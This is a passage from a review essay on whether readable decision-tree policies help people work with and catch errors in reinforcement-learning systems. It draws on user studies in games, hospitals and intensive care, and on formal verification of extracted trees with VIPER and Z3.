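The paper charts relative building times but gives no averages in minutes, so it is hard to tell whether these differences would matter in practice. The evidence is also fairly weak, because the reported test statistics imply p-values of about 0.04 for both of the experts' results, and the researchers decided to split the participants only after seeing the solo times.

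If the pattern is real, it is discouraging for the labour ward. Even the "novices" knew the game, and the resource nurse is an expert in her own task, which makes her much more like the faster builders.

Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts could already anticipate a cooperative robot, so paying attention to the explanation hindered them more than it helped. They think the trees overloaded the novices. The novices could probably read the trees, because the tutorial included questions to check this. But participants' answers to a standard workload questionnaire did not differ significantly between explanations, so the overload is inferred from the building times. The questionnaire may have missed it, because there were few participants and its internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) was only 0.68.

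Both expert and novice participants still rated the robot as more intelligent and a better teammate when they could see its trees.

A later paper, *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, tested a learned policy instead of a handwritten one. Its 38 participants played Overcooked-AI, a cooking game in which the person and the computer have the same abilities. The policy repeatedly chose one of twelve subtasks, such as "place onion in pot", and participants received these choices as text, as speech or not at all. Neither format significantly improved performance, although the study was too small to detect moderate effects. Speech weakened participants' sense of a bond with the computer.

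Status lines may help less with such a policy because it does not plan ahead. It rechooses its subtask at every step, so a message may be out of date before the player can respond. In a pilot study, people could not keep up with messages that changed at every step, so the researchers switched to sending them only at moments that mattered for coordination.

### One rule instead of a whole policy

Bastani and colleagues instead showed people a single rule, chosen to correct the mistakes that most hurt players' performance. In their game, the player assigns jobs to a chef, a sous-chef and a server to make four burgers. Each burger needs chopping, cooking and plating, in that order, and the workers differ in how quickly they do each job. As on the ward, giving someone the wrong job now can block a better assignment later.

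The researchers first recorded games by people who had no tips. They also calculated Q*(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s and playing perfectly afterwards. For each possible tip, they went through the recorded decisions and worked out what would change if players had followed it:

gain = Σ [Q*(s, action with the tip) − Q*(s, player's own action)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tip "let the server cook" would have changed two recorded decisions, one leading to a finish three steps sooner and the other to a finish one step later. If each step loses the player one point, the tip's gain is 3 − 1 = 2. A tip that changed ten decisions without saving any time would have a gain of zero. The method picks the tip with the largest gain. It assumes that a tip doesn't greatly alter which situations players get into, and the researchers report that this was roughly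 true in their game.

They then tested the tips on 1,317 new players, who played three rounds with all three workers, and on 1,011 others, who lost the chef after two rounds and played four more without him. The researchers assigned players at random to four groups. For the rounds without the chef, the groups received these tips:

| How the researchers chose the tip | Tip |
| --- | --- |
| Largest gain | Server should cook twice |
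| Most popular with earlier players | Server should cook once |
| Based on how often players departed from the best policy, not how much it cost them | Sous-chef should plate twice |
| No tip | None |

With all three workers, players who had the largest-gain tip ("Chef should never plate") finished the last round in an average of 22.5 steps, against a minimum of 20. Without the chef, they averaged 37.1 steps, against a minimum of 34. They were significantly faster than each of the other groups in both versions. The benefit was clearest without the chef, where players with no tip took four rounds to match the first-round speed of players with the tip. By the last round, 19% of those with the tip had found a perfect schedule, compared with less than 1% of every other group.

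Three of the groups read rules of about the same length, so the advantage must have come from what the rule said, not from having something to read. The frequency-based tip even made players slower than having no tip, although the best policy does have the sous-chef plate twice. The researchers think it failed because it concerned the end of the game, when little time could still be saved. This matters for readable policies in general because a large tree contains many rules that are correct but hardly affect the outcome, and readers can't easily tell them from the few that do.

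Players also needed time to benefit from the tip. Letting a slow worker cook seemed wrong to many of them, and one wrote, "I ignored the tip at first". The share who followed the tip more than doubled over the four rounds. Players given the tip also became more likely to follow other parts of the best policy that they had not been shown, so they were learning about the problem and not just obeying.

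This method needs a reliable way to calculate the consequences of each action. The researchers had one because the game was small enough to solve. They suggest that employers could instead compare ordinary workers with the best ones. On a ward, this comparison would bring back the problem that good schedulers have different styles.

### Reading a policy or changing it

A tip can help only if the person can act on it. When a teammate's policy is the problem, understanding it may be of little use to someone who can't change it. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* tested this directly with 50 people playing Overcooked-AI. This time the trees were learned, by reinforcement learning. Each person played four rounds in each of two kitchens, in one of five groups of ten:

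| Group | Teammate's policy | What happened between rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Editing | Tree | Players saw the tree and could rewrite it |
| Retraining | Tree | The computer retrained the tree for five minutes, then players saw it |
| Reading only | Tree | Players saw the tree |
| Hidden tree | The same tree | Players saw nothing |
| Hidden network | Neural network | Players saw nothing |

This design separates three possible sources of improvement. The teammate's policy is the same in the reading-only and hidden-tree groups, so comparing them shows the effect of reading it. Comparing the editing group with the reading-only group shows what being able to change the policy adds. The hidden network shows how much depends on having a better policy.

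Reading the tree without being able to edit it produced no measurable benefit in either kitchen. In the kitchen where players could choose whether to cooperate, people who could edit the tree reached higher best scores than those who could only read it and those who never saw it (p < 0.05 for both). Editing had no significant advantage in the other kitchen, where a barrier forced the players to pass ingredients to each other.

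The hidden network did best overall. In the kitchen with the barrier, it beat all four groups with trees. In the other kitchen, it beat every group except the one that could edit the tree. The network started with a large advantage. In simulated games before the study, it scored 403 to the tree's 315 in the first kitchen and 295 to 171 in the second. Editing made up some of this difference. But a simple handwritten strategy, in which the players share ingredients, scored 408 in simulation in the second kitchen, and no group came close.

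The result for reading is less conclusive than it looks. With ten people per group, a simple comparison of two groups has 80% power only for standardised effects of about 1.3 or more, so the study could have missed a large benefit. There was also very little to read, because the trees had only two and three endings after the researchers removed redundant branches. A player might learn that much by watching her teammate for a minute.

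Editors could expand the tree to 16 endings, so part of their advantage probably came from replacing a crude policy with a more detailed one. They still had to read and understand the tree to improve it, but reading helped through the changes they made. In the kitchen where editing helped, only the editing and retraining groups, which both had a policy that could change, improved significantly from round to round (p < 0.01 for both).

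Editing worked better for some people than for others. In this kitchen, people familiar with decision trees improved more than others (p < 0.01). The editing tool's average usability score was 58 out of 100, with a standard deviation of almost 28, so some users found it easy and others very hard. A nurse with no experience of decision trees might need a different way to change the policy.

### Changing a policy in plain language

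*InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) let people change a policy by describing what it should do. The 34 participants taught a computer to drive in a racing game, and 29 reported little or no experience developing AI. Half taught it only by driving the car themselves, and the computer fitted a neural network to their driving. The other half could also type instructions, such as "Stay within the grey track".

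A large language model turned the instructions into a short program. For example, the program might steer based on the car's heading and its distance from the middle of the road ahead. The computer then set the program's numbers, such as how sharply to steer, from the participant's driving. Participants could read an English summary of the strategy, watch the car drive, and add or remove instructions and demonstrations until they were satisfied.

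The two groups' cars were about equally fast on the training track under normal conditions. The cars taught with instructions were significantly faster on new tracks, from awkward starting positions, and when the researchers added random errors to the controls (corrected p between 0.03 and 0.05 for each). They also needed 44% less demonstration data.

To find out why, Zhu and colleagues retrained the cars on the same demonstrations in two other ways. In one, the language model wrote the program without seeing the participant's instructions. In the other, it used the instructions only to select and prepare the inputs for a neural network. Both versions did significantly worse, so the cars' original performance depended on both the readable program and the participants' knowledge.

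The study doesn't show whether reading the summary helped, because no group gave instructions without seeing one. Some people do seem to have used it. One participant's summary described the sharpness of corners with a quantity called "border", and she then used that term to write a precise instruction to accelerate when "border" was below 0.4. But the summary covered only the program's structure and some of its constants, not the numbers learned from her driving.

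Writing instructions may have taken extra time. People who could use them spent an average of 36 minutes on the study, compared with 28 for the others, but the difference was not significant. The researchers conclude that instructions made the system no less usable. The average usability scores were almost identical, at 27.76 and 27.82, but the paper's p-value of 0.0235 doesn't match its t of 0.059, which would give a one-sided p of about 0.48. The printed averages and standard deviations give a 90% confidence interval of about −1.8 to 1.6 points for the difference, so the conclusion is reasonable if a loss of less than two points is too small to matter.

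### When is reading worth the time?

Reading an explanation saves time overall only if it prevents delays that add up to more than the time spent reading. Suppose a nurse takes ten seconds to read the reason for a recommendation, and reading it improves one decision in 50, each time avoiding a 15-minute delay. Reading then saves an average of 900/50 = 18 seconds per decision, more than the ten it takes. A more experienced nurse might have avoided four out of five of those delays anyway, so reading would save her only 3.6 seconds per decision and still take ten. These numbers are invented, but they show how the same explanation could help a novice and slow down an expert, even if both understood it perfectly.

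Reading the policy is riskier under time pressure, because the nurse may miss something else. In Minecraft, people had to read while building, whereas the players who edited trees did so between rounds, with no time limit. It would therefore make sense for nurses to study a scheduling tree before a shift or when reviewing past cases, and to see only a short reason during the shift.

A shorter explanation takes less effort to read, but it also has to contain the right information. In the taxi game in *ADESSE* (Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 28 people chose where to drive next with advice from a learned policy. They played once with five saliency maps, each for a different input, and once with a single map that showed where demand for taxis was high and used an arrow in each square to show the policy's preferred move. Players could also see a short list of the facts behind the predicted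 demand at places along the recommended route.

The arrows were darker where the choice mattered more. The researchers measured importance as the difference between the expected future rewards of the best and worst moves. If the best move from a square is worth 12 points and the worst 11, the importance is 1 and the arrow is pale. If the worst is worth 3, the importance is 9 and the arrow is darker. The shading lets a driver in a hurry see which choices deserve thought.

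People took an average of 38.8 seconds to choose a move with the single map and 52.8 seconds with the five saliency maps (p = 0.007), and they were more satisfied with the single map. They also earned more points with it, 98.2 compared with 90.2. This difference was not significant (p = 0.08), although the abstract lists it among the significant results. Schleibaum and colleagues did not test advice without an explanation, so the time saved might show only that one map is quicker to read than five. People might have been quicker still with advice alone. The fraud analysts in the earlier experiment decided fastest when they had a risk score and no explanation.

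A scheduling system could use the same measure of importance to decide when to interrupt a nurse. If starting the caesarean now or in five minutes makes little difference, the system could show only the recommendation. If one of the options could leave an emergency without an operating room, it could also show the path through the tree and give her time to object. But the measure depends on the policy's estimates of future reward. If those estimates didn't account for a danger, the system would mark the decision as unimportant, and the nurse would have less reason to check a recommendation that could be dangerous.

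## Do people notice when a readable policy is wrong?

Following a recommendation helps only if the recommendation is right. The third NeurIPS reviewer asked how likely users are to find a model's flaws. Tracing studies don't test this. In experiments that do, researchers give people some bad advice and count how often they take it.

People show *appropriate reliance* if they follow advice when it is right and override it when it is wrong. There are two ways to fail:

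| | Nurse follows the advice | Nurse overrides the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice is right | Appropriate | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate |

Many studies report only how often people agree with the system, which counts agreement with right and wrong recommendations together. In an invented example, a nurse receives 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. Overriding a right one delays a patient by 2 minutes, and following a wrong one delays a patient by 30 minutes.

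| | Recommendation only | Recommendation and tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right advice followed | 72 of 90 | 85 of 90 |
| Wrong advice followed | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Overall agreement | 76% | 93% |
| Correct decisions | 78% | 87% |
| Total delay | 156 minutes | 250 minutes |

With the tree, the nurse agrees with the advice more often and makes more correct decisions, but her patients wait longer. A study can show this only if it reports results for right and wrong advice separately.

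### A clear model whose mistakes people missed

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether seeing how a model works helps people correct it. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with help from a model that calculated a weighted sum of either two facts about each apartment (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some people saw the weights (a "clear" model) and others saw only the predictions (a "black box"). Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so the groups differed almost entirely in how the researchers presented the model.

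The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. For each of 12 apartments, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model adds $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, so the bathrooms added more to the prediction ($1.05 million) than the floor area did ($726,000). The model did not adjust for how few bathrooms a one-bedroom apartment needs, and its prediction was much too high.

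In the first experiment, people were best at guessing the predictions of the clear model with two facts (p < 0.001). The test statistics imply a large advantage over the other three versions, about 0.9 in standardised terms. Clarity alone doesn't explain this, because people were worst at guessing the predictions of the clear model with eight facts. On the last apartment, however, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). The same thing happened in a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels (p < 0.001). Seeing the weights made people worse at correcting the error, but this effect was smaller, about 0.2 in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second.

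For another unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people's estimates could be compared with the real sale price. People shown any of the models made less accurate estimates than people shown none, and those who saw the model's weights did worse than those who didn't. On ordinary apartments, having a model helped, but people would have done better still by accepting its predictions. They did not follow the clear two-fact model any more closely than the opaque eight-fact one.

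Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the odd mix of rooms. Guessing the model's prediction may also have accidentally helped people with a black box. They seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed a lower prediction, which may have kept their own estimates down. But when the researchers later dropped the guessing step, people with the clear model still did worse, so the guesses can't be the whole explanation. Overload remains an inference, since nobody recorded what participants looked at.

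Pricing an apartment also differs from following a policy, because one estimate doesn't affect the next apartment, and a weighted sum is not a tree. But a tree could distract its readers in a similar way, because it shows only the facts it tests. The two-question tree for the labour ward tests whether an operating room is free, but not whether an anaesthetist is. If no anaesthetist is available, a nurse who checks the path to "start the caesarean" will still find every step correct, and may be less likely to think of the anaesthetist than if she had considered the case from scratch.

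### Nurses and doctors who never saw the policy

Experts can catch many mistakes without seeing a policy. For example, the 15 labour nurses in the earlier trial rejected 88% of the bad recommendations. In *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care*, Gombolay, Yang and colleagues (2018) ran a similar experiment with 24 nurses and doctors to test whether it matters who delivers the advice. They cite an earlier experiment in which every participant followed a robot during a mock fire, even when it led them along unsafe routes.

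Each participant played the ward simulation four times, and each ten-minute game covered four hours of ward time. A small humanoid robot gave the advice in two games and a computer in the other two. Each gave good advice in one game and bad advice in the other. Both used the same synthetic voice and showed the same text. Participants couldn't accept or reject a recommendation until the voice had finished.

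The participants accepted 90% of the good advice, which came from a policy that had learned from experts' decisions. They made similar numbers of errors with the robot and the computer, counting both bad advice accepted and good advice rejected. When the quality of the advice changed partway through, their performance dropped more with the computer. This apparent advantage for the robot is tentative because the researchers reported results from 17 people before extending the sample to 24, and adding participants after seeing the results can make false positives more likely. With so few people, the similar error rates are also weak evidence that the robot and the computer are equally safe.

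Participants could not see the policy in either experiment, so they recognized bad advice from their knowledge of the work. If nurses already reject 88% of bad advice, a readable tree can help them only with the other 12%, and it might lead them to accept some bad advice they would otherwise have rejected.

However, these mistakes were probably easier to catch than those of a working system. About half the advice was bad, which gave people good reason to be suspicious, and the bad advice came in blocks, so anyone who spotted one poor recommendation could expect more. People using a scheduler that makes one serious mistake a month would have neither of these clues.

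### Intensive-care doctors and a policy for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Doctors treat the resulting circulation problems with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Too much or too little of either can be fatal, but nobody knows the best doses for a particular patient. The AI Clinician, a policy trained by reinforcement learning on past hospital records, recommends doses. It sorts patients into 750 groups and assigns each group one of 25 treatments, which combine five levels of fluid with five of vasopressor.

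The policy is therefore a table with 750 rows, and anyone could look up the treatment for a given group. But the groups come from a clustering program and have no medical names, so a reader cannot tell from the table why a patient belongs in a group or why that group's treatment suits her.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested advice from this policy on 86 intensive-care doctors. Each doctor prescribed for 16 patients on a computer. For some patients they had no advice, and for others they saw what other doctors had prescribed, the policy's recommendation, or the recommendation with a list of the facts that had influenced it most. When doctors saw the recommendation, their fluid doses differed from those prescribed without advice by an average of 90 ml per hour. When they also saw the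 explanation, the difference was 85 ml per hour. The vasopressor doses differed by the same amount with or without the explanation.

The advice changed what doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation made little difference to the size of the change. Doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the explained advice more closely. Because the right doses are unknown, the study measured how much the advice influenced doctors, not whether they relied on it appropriately. Some doctors commented that the facts in the explanations did not seem medically plausible.

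Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, rebuilt the same policy from newer records and asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud as they used it. The researchers chose four cases in which the policy disagreed with what most clinicians had done. Each participant treated one patient without advice, one with a written recommendation, one with an added chart of influential facts, and one with a ranking of five possible treatments.

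Participants chose the policy's treatment about 42% of the time, whichever form the advice took, compared with an expected 33% if they had not seen the advice. They still rated the advice as more useful when it came with the chart of facts (p = 0.018), though familiarity may explain some of the difference because these conditions always came in the same order.

Participants' comments during the cases showed four ways of using the advice. Seven people ignored it in every case, and two always accepted at least part of it. Three either accepted a recommendation in full or dismissed it, depending mostly on how sure they were. The other twelve negotiated, for example by accepting a vasopressor but adding fluids, or by agreeing with the treatment but waiting a few hours to see if fluids were enough.

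Negotiation doesn't fit the two-by-two table, because the patient may receive a treatment that neither the policy nor the doctor would have chosen alone. Without advice, participants made the same choice as most senior doctors 63% of the time. With advice this fell to 50%, but only 6 of the 36 choices that differed from the senior doctors' fully matched the policy. The differences were not statistically significant. If the differences are real, estimates of how many lives the policy could save would not apply, because those estimates assume that doctors follow it at every step.

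Participants found at least one real fault without needing an explanation. The middle fluid level was only 75 ml over four hours, which one participant compared to "sprinkling water on her". The levels came from dividing past doses into equal-sized groups, and presumably most four-hour periods in the records involved little fluid. Explanations also occasionally led people to reject advice. One doctor overrode a recommendation because they couldn't see why low blood urea nitrogen should call for fluids. Nobody can say whether this was a good decision. The chart was not enough to tell, because it showed why the patient belonged to her patient group but not why the treatment suited that group.

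### Unsafe advice at the bedside

To measure whether doctors catch mistakes, researchers need advice that is clearly wrong. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, wrote the advice themselves instead of using a real policy. Thirty-eight doctors each saw six simulated patients in a mock ward with a mannequin, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. Four recommendations were safe, and two were unsafe because they called for extreme doses. The doctors prescribed before and after seeing each recommendation, which came with four kinds of explanation. They also said whether they would stop the system if it were about to give the treatment automatically. The published percentages imply these totals:

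| Recommendation | Let through | Stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe (152) | 108 | 44 |
| Unsafe (76) | 13 | 63 |

The doctors stopped only 83% of the unsafe recommendations, even though they had no time pressure and the doses were extreme. The paper's abstract reports 92%, which also counts cases where a doctor asked for a senior opinion instead of stopping the advice. The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, which would lose much of the benefit of a policy that prescribed better than doctors.

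Even advice that doctors reject can affect what they do. Vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 units after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. Festor and colleagues also measured influence relative to the size of the disagreement:

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (advised dose − first dose)

Suppose a doctor first chooses a dose of 0.10. If the system advises 0.15 and she moves to 0.11, the influence is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. If it advises 0.50 and she moves to 0.18, the influence is again 0.2, but the dose has changed eight times as much. In the experiment, influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. So a doctor could refuse an extreme dose and still move her own dose towards it, much as people with a pricing model overvalued the unusual apartment.

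Nineteen of the doctors wore working eye-tracking glasses. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) report in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* that these doctors looked at the system's screen more often when its advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe (p = 0.002). The explanations received 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but this difference was not significant. The researchers found no sign that explanations protected the doctors from bad advice, but acknowledge that their sample was too small to rule this out. Testing whether the doctors would have missed more mistakes without explanations would also require a group that saw none.

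A 2026 study of insulin doses, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, made that comparison with only eight clinicians. They worked from the records of 40 patients with no advice, with a recommended dose, or with a recommended dose and an explanation. Their accuracy, judged against an expert panel, improved slightly but not significantly. Such an average could also hide the pattern in the invented example, where decisions were better when the advice was right and worse when it was wrong.

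### Knowing when to take over

Someone supervising a self-driving car or a delivery robot has to notice a problem while the policy is acting and, unlike a nurse considering a recommendation, may have no time to read an explanation. In *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025) therefore tried to teach people about a policy beforehand, using short recordings of its behaviour.

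In their model, a person can take over from the policy for a fixed number of steps, but doing so carries a penalty. Roughly, she should take over if she would outscore the policy by more than the penalty. If the penalty is 10 points, she should take over to gain 25 points by steering the car out of danger, but not to gain 2 points by stopping it from changing lanes pointlessly on an empty road. She therefore needs to know where the policy fails badly, but not everything it does.

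The researchers trained a program to imitate the policy from a handful of recordings, scored each set of recordings by how well the program then predicted the policy's actions elsewhere, and searched for the highest-scoring set. They built a car that drove well in three lanes but could only speed up, or only slow down, in the leftmost lane. The 160 participants watched five recordings from either a high-scoring or a low-scoring set. They then saw pairs of paused scenes and chose the one in which they would take over. Those who had watched the high-scoring set chose more accurately (p = 0.02).

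This is encouraging, but participants always had to take over in one of the two scenes, so the test couldn't measure whether they would intervene too often. It also lacked a control group that saw no recordings. Recordings score well when they make the policy predictable in general, so a high-scoring set could leave out a serious fault that rarely occurs.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

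The best-tested remedy is a warning that a case is unusual. In their fourth experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues randomly assigned 800 people to see a clear or an opaque model, with or without a message pointing out the strange combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people with the clear model again corrected its mistakes less than people with the opaque one. With the message, people moved further from the inflated predictions (p < 0.001), and the two groups no longer differed significantly.

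But the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual, whereas a hospital system would have to identify unusual cases itself. If 4 of 200 decisions are unusual, and a detector flags 3 of them along with 5% of the ordinary ones, about 10 of its 13 warnings will be false alarms. Nurses might soon learn to ignore the warnings. Like the tree, a detector could also miss the shortage of anaesthetists if its inputs don't include it.

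There is weaker evidence that asking people for their own judgement first helps them notice mistakes. In the third apartment experiment, about 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they learned that there was a model, then revised their estimates. This time, people with the clear model corrected its mistakes about as well as the others. The researchers suggest that estimating first made people look properly at each apartment. But they did not randomly assign people to estimate first or not, so the evidence of improvement comes from a comparison with earlier experiments that differed in other ways. The doctors in the mock ward also prescribed before seeing the advice, and they still let through 13 unsafe recommendations.

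The driving study is the closest evidence on training people about a policy's failures, but it compared better and worse summaries of behaviour and did not test lessons about failures. An earlier pilot suggests that showing people failures carries a risk. When the recordings included collisions, participants tended to associate that car with collisions in general and paid less attention to its speed and lane changes. A nurse who sees a scheduler's worst mistakes might likewise learn that it is dangerous without learning which situations make it dangerous.

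Second opinions are already normal practice in hospitals. Doctors in the mock ward asked for one more often after unsafe advice (57% of cases) than after safe advice (36%, p = 0.005). It is less certain that this would have helped, because no senior doctor reviewed the cases. Colleagues can also talk doctors out of valid objections. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, withdrew theirs when the researcher playing the nurse argued for the unsafe advice.

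Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also propose hiding a model's workings until someone asks for them, but they did not test this. On the ward, a nurse could enter her own choice, see the recommendation, and open the tree only if the two differed. She wouldn't have to read the tree when she agrees, but this would not help her catch mistakes she shares with the policy. If someone can describe such a mistake in advance, for example leaving an emergency without an operating room, software may be able to search the tree for it.

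## Can a readable policy be trusted where mistakes endanger people?

Supporters of readable policies promise that people can search a tree for dangerous rules. Paleja and colleagues argue that people can use readable trees to check safety constraints, follow each decision, and hold machines accountable. They have hospitals and factories in mind, and the same argument applies to vehicles.

They cite a book about checklists and a trial of a surgical safety checklist to support this. Those works are evidence on whether people make fewer mistakes when they follow clear steps, but not on whether anyone can find the faults in a learned tree. The experiments by Paleja and colleagues measured accuracy and readers' understanding, not safety.

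### What a reader can check and what a computer can prove

A person reading the tree would have to check every ending to confirm that a safety rule always holds. If danger can build up over several decisions, they would also have to check every sequence of endings. A tree with 385 endings has 148,225 possible sequences of two decisions and about 57 million of three, so a computer should do the checking.

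But a computer checks only the rules that someone gives it. If no rule mentions anaesthetists, the check will miss that the tree ignores whether one is free. A nurse might notice, because she knows what the work requires. She can also judge whether a test makes medical sense, which no solver can do.

A readable path shows which test led to a bad decision, which could help an investigator work out whether a developer chose a poor threshold or a clerk entered a wrong fact. It doesn't settle who should be held responsible for the harm. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* defines accountability more narrowly, as the ability to trace every decision to a specific version of the model. Good records make this possible for an opaque network too. With a personalised tree, the records would also have to include ω, because the same tree can recommend different actions for different schedulers.

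### How VIPER copies a network into a tree

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, developed VIPER to produce trees that a computer can check. It starts with a trained neural network and an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward if the policy takes action a in state s and the network makes all later decisions. It then repeats the DAgger loop, in which the latest tree acts and the computer adds the network's choices to the records, but with an extra step before it fits each new tree. In this step, VIPER draws a new set of examples from all the records, choosing costly states more often. After the last round, it keeps the best tree. To decide how often to draw each state, it uses the weight

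w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the expected reward if the network chooses the action, and min Q(s, a) is the expected reward after the worst action. Schleibaum and colleagues used much the same gap to shade the arrows on their taxi map. VIPER draws a state with a weight of 30 thirty times as often as one with a weight of 1.

The researchers constructed an example to show why counting mistakes isn't enough. One policy disagrees with the expert in a single state but earns no reward, because that state is where the expert turns off to collect it. Another policy disagrees in almost every state but still earns nearly the maximum.

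The weighting also produced smaller trees. In the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes (counting both questions and endings) for a perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967. The researchers proved a performance guarantee for a related method, but not for VIPER itself, because the usual way of fitting trees doesn't meet the proof's conditions.

*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) later reported that VIPER's trees still don't give the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that the method produces poor policies when no tree can approximate the network well. A tree with 769 nodes is also far too large for a person to read, so VIPER's trees are better suited to checking by software than to reading by nurses.

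### How a solver looks for a failure

The researchers checked some of their trees with Z3, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. The constraints described where the system may start, how it changes from one step to the next under the tree's control, and what counts as a failure. Any values that satisfy all of them describe a situation in which the policy fails. If Z3 proves that no such values exist, the policy can't fail anywhere in the model, and this proof covers infinitely many states, which simulation can't do.

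In a simplified version of Pong, a ball bounces off the walls and the player moves a paddle along the bottom. To prove that the player never misses, the researchers asked whether every ball that starts in the upper half of the screen returns there within a fixed number of steps. If so, the player can never lose, because the same argument applies after each return.

The tree had 31 nodes and had played perfectly in tests, but Z3 found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The original network didn't have this fault, so the copying had introduced it. By studying the failure, the researchers found a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action, and they added a question at the top of the tree to prevent it. Z3 then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Making the paddle slightly longer also worked, although that changes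 the game instead of the policy.

The other results were narrower:

| Task | Nodes | What the researchers proved | Main restriction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simplified Pong | 31, before the repair | The player never misses | Limited range of starting positions and speeds |
| Cart pole, moving right | 3 | The pole stays close enough to upright | Ten steps, with simplified physics |
| Cart pole, standing still | 3 | The system settles back to upright | Very small disturbances, with approximate physics |
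| Atari Pong | 769 | Small changes in the input don't change the action | Five states only |

The result for the largest tree does not prove that the policy is safe, since a policy can keep choosing the same bad action. The researchers couldn't prove more because they had no model of how Atari Pong behaves.

The cart-pole tree in the third row followed an earlier one that earned a perfect reward without being stable, because the reward required only that the pole not fall too far. The researchers had to train another tree from a different controller to get a stable one.

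Checking the tree took just under three seconds for each of the five Atari states. A tool for checking neural networks took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of them and did not finish the fifth within an hour. Tools for checking networks have improved since 2018, so the difference may be smaller now.

### Checking a scheduling tree

The same method can check a rule that matters in factories, that two workers must never share a location. In this invented example, a worker has just become free. She can do an urgent job at bench 1, do a routine job at bench 2, or wait in an open area where any number of people may stand. A colleague is already at one of the benches or in the waiting area. The tree asks two questions:

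1. Is the urgent job due in less than 30 minutes? If yes, go to bench 1. If no, go to question 2.
2. Is bench 2 free? If yes, go there. If no, wait.

Let d be the minutes until the deadline, b the colleague's current location and a the location the tree chooses, with 0 for the waiting area. Let b′ be the colleague's location when the worker arrives. The tree becomes three constraints:

- If d < 30, then a = 1.
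- If d ≥ 30 and b ≠ 2, then a = 2.
- If d ≥ 30 and b = 2, then a = 0.

The model of the environment adds a fourth, b′ = b, which means that the colleague does not move. A solver would then search for a failure, a = b′ with a ≠ 0, in which the tree sends the worker to a bench that her colleague is using. It would find one at once. If d = 20 and b = 1, the tree sends the worker to bench 1, because it checks whether bench 2 is free but never checks bench 1.

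The planner can repair the tree by adding a question after a "yes" to the first, asking whether bench 1 is free. If it isn't, the worker waits. The tree now sends her to bench 1 only if b ≠ 1 and to bench 2 only if b ≠ 2. Since b′ = b, the two workers can't meet at a bench, and the solver would report that no failure exists.

But if the colleague can move at the same time, the planner has to replace b′ = b with "b′ can be 0, 1 or 2", and the same tree fails again. With d = 20, b = 0 and b′ = 1, both workers set off for an empty bench and arrive together. To be safe, the tree would have to count a bench as free only when nobody is at it or on the way to it.

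### What a proof leaves out

The first proof in this example was correct, but it assumed that the colleague stood still. Every such proof covers only the modelled environment. The VIPER researchers had to simplify even the known equations of cart pole, and no equations predict how long a birth will take. A hospital could sensibly prove that a policy follows rules about rooms and staff, which it can describe exactly, but a proof that no patient ever waits too long would rest on guesses about how labour progresses.

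The facts supplied to the policy may also be wrong. If the colleague forgets to log in at bench 1, the tree will treat the bench as free. A solver can account for this danger only if someone represents the recorded location and the real one with separate symbols that can differ.

The tree can also learn bad habits from the people whose decisions it is trained on. Paleja and colleagues acknowledge that their trees will be biased towards the demonstrators and won't represent kinds of people missing from the training data. If every recorded planner let workers share a bench on busy days, the tree would probably do the same. A solver would catch this if someone had written a rule against sharing, but it would miss a harmful habit that nobody had thought to forbid. In the pneumonia case that Lipton describes, the rule "asthma, so lower priority" was unsafe even though it was easy to read.

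The proof must also apply to the policy in use. A proof about a discretised tree doesn't cover the graded tree it came from. If the tree's questions depend on ω, the solver has to allow every value ω could take. Otherwise, the proof will cover only the schedulers whose styles someone checked.

### Explaining the safety rules instead of the whole policy

A different approach keeps the neural network but adds a program, called a *shield*, that blocks its dangerous actions. A shield is usually a long table of the actions permitted in each state, so people can't easily tell why it blocked an action. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues turn this table into small decision trees.

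They begin with a model of the environment and a safety rule, and calculate the risk of each action:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × risk(s′)

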